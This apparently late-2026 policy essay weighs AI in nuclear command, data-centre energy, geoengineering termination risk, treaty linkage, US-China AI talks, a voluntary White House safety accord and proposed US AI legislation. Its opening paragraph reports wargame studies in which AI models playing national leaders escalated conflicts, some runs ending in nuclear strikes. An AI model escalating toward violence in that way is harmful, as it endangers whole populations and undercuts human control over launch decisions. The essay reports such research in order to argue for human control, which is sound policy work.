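AI could make nuclear war more likely. The United States plans to link its nuclear command to a wider military network in which AI helps sort information and speed up decisions. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five AI models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts to some extent, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now old, but a later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Neither study shows what a real leader would do with an AI adviser, but both are reasons to keep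 such systems away from launch decisions. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and recommends agreeing on red lines instead.

AI also uses a great deal of electricity. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would more than double their consumption by 2030, to just under 3 per cent of the world's total. This growth makes it harder to close gas and coal plants in places with many data centres. But it is a small part of the climate problem, so a treaty to slow down AI would be a poor substitute for climate policy.

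Solar geoengineering, the stratospheric spraying in Kemp's scenario, would connect the climate to almost every other danger, because the particles fall out within a year or two and somebody has to keep spraying. If the spraying had offset 1°C of warming and then stopped, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, several times faster than the world is warming now. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that countries could guard against this fairly easily by keeping spare aircraft in several places, since they would have months to resume. That works for a storm or a local war, but after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, the countries with the spare aircraft might not be able to fly them.

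These connections don't mean one treaty should cover everything. Missile inspectors know little about forests or AI training runs. Nuclear treaties typically last a decade or more and climate targets run to 2050, while AI models change within months. The countries that matter also differ. Brazil and Indonesia are essential to any agreement on tropical forests, but neither has nuclear weapons or builds the most advanced AI.

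Tying the negotiations together could also make them all fail. If talks on three dangers each have an independent, even chance of success, at least one succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, but governments that insist on settling all three or none succeed only 12.5 per cent of the time. Linking issues sometimes helps, because a country that gains little from one agreement can accept it in return for another. But it can also spread disputes from one issue to another. Beijing has threatened countermeasures over American chip restrictions, and analysts fear that it could limit rare earth exports again, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

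It makes more sense to negotiate on each danger separately and combine efforts where two overlap. For instance, drafting a rule about AI in nuclear command requires both AI researchers and missile officers, but states can agree on it without first concluding a climate treaty.

### Agreements and proposals at the end of 2026

The United States and China have also made the most progress on such a rule. In May 2024 they held talks on AI in Geneva, but the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

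The United States and China started again in September 2026, when they agreed on the new dialogue and incident channel at a summit in Washington. Trump said the United States was still "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was leading by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. Both governments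 may keep such a rule willingly, since few commanders want a machine to start a war. The rule will be harder to keep during a war if letting machines decide allows one side to act faster.

The incident channel is also vague. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asks who will answer the call and whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a hack or a market crash. A channel could be valuable if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid and the first country's government had to explain that it had not ordered an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

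At home, the American government relies on promises. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord creates neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

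In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also chooses its own auditor. The accord may make the companies' conduct easier to compare, but a company that breaks its promise suffers only some damage to its reputation.

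Amodei wants Congress to go further. On 30 November he proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before they train or use an advanced model, and would let the government block models that outside testers found unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

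The plan has critics on several sides. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to Amodei's first essay in September. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts the industry should police itself, particularly on the advice of the company that is winning.

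David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, worries about smaller companies. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that a safety bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company with 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example would pass that limit in a month, so his complaint about a fixed limit is reasonable. Congress could raise the limit over time, although smaller models may also become dangerous as methods improve.

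An American law would bind only companies within reach of American courts, but it could give the US government something to offer in a later negotiation. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many of them want to regulate AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

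The United Nations has far more members but much less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Like the IPCC, the panel can tell governments what researchers know, but it cannot inspect a company or limit a training run. The United States has the most advanced models, and Trump has said it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so it is unlikely to give the UN those powers soon.
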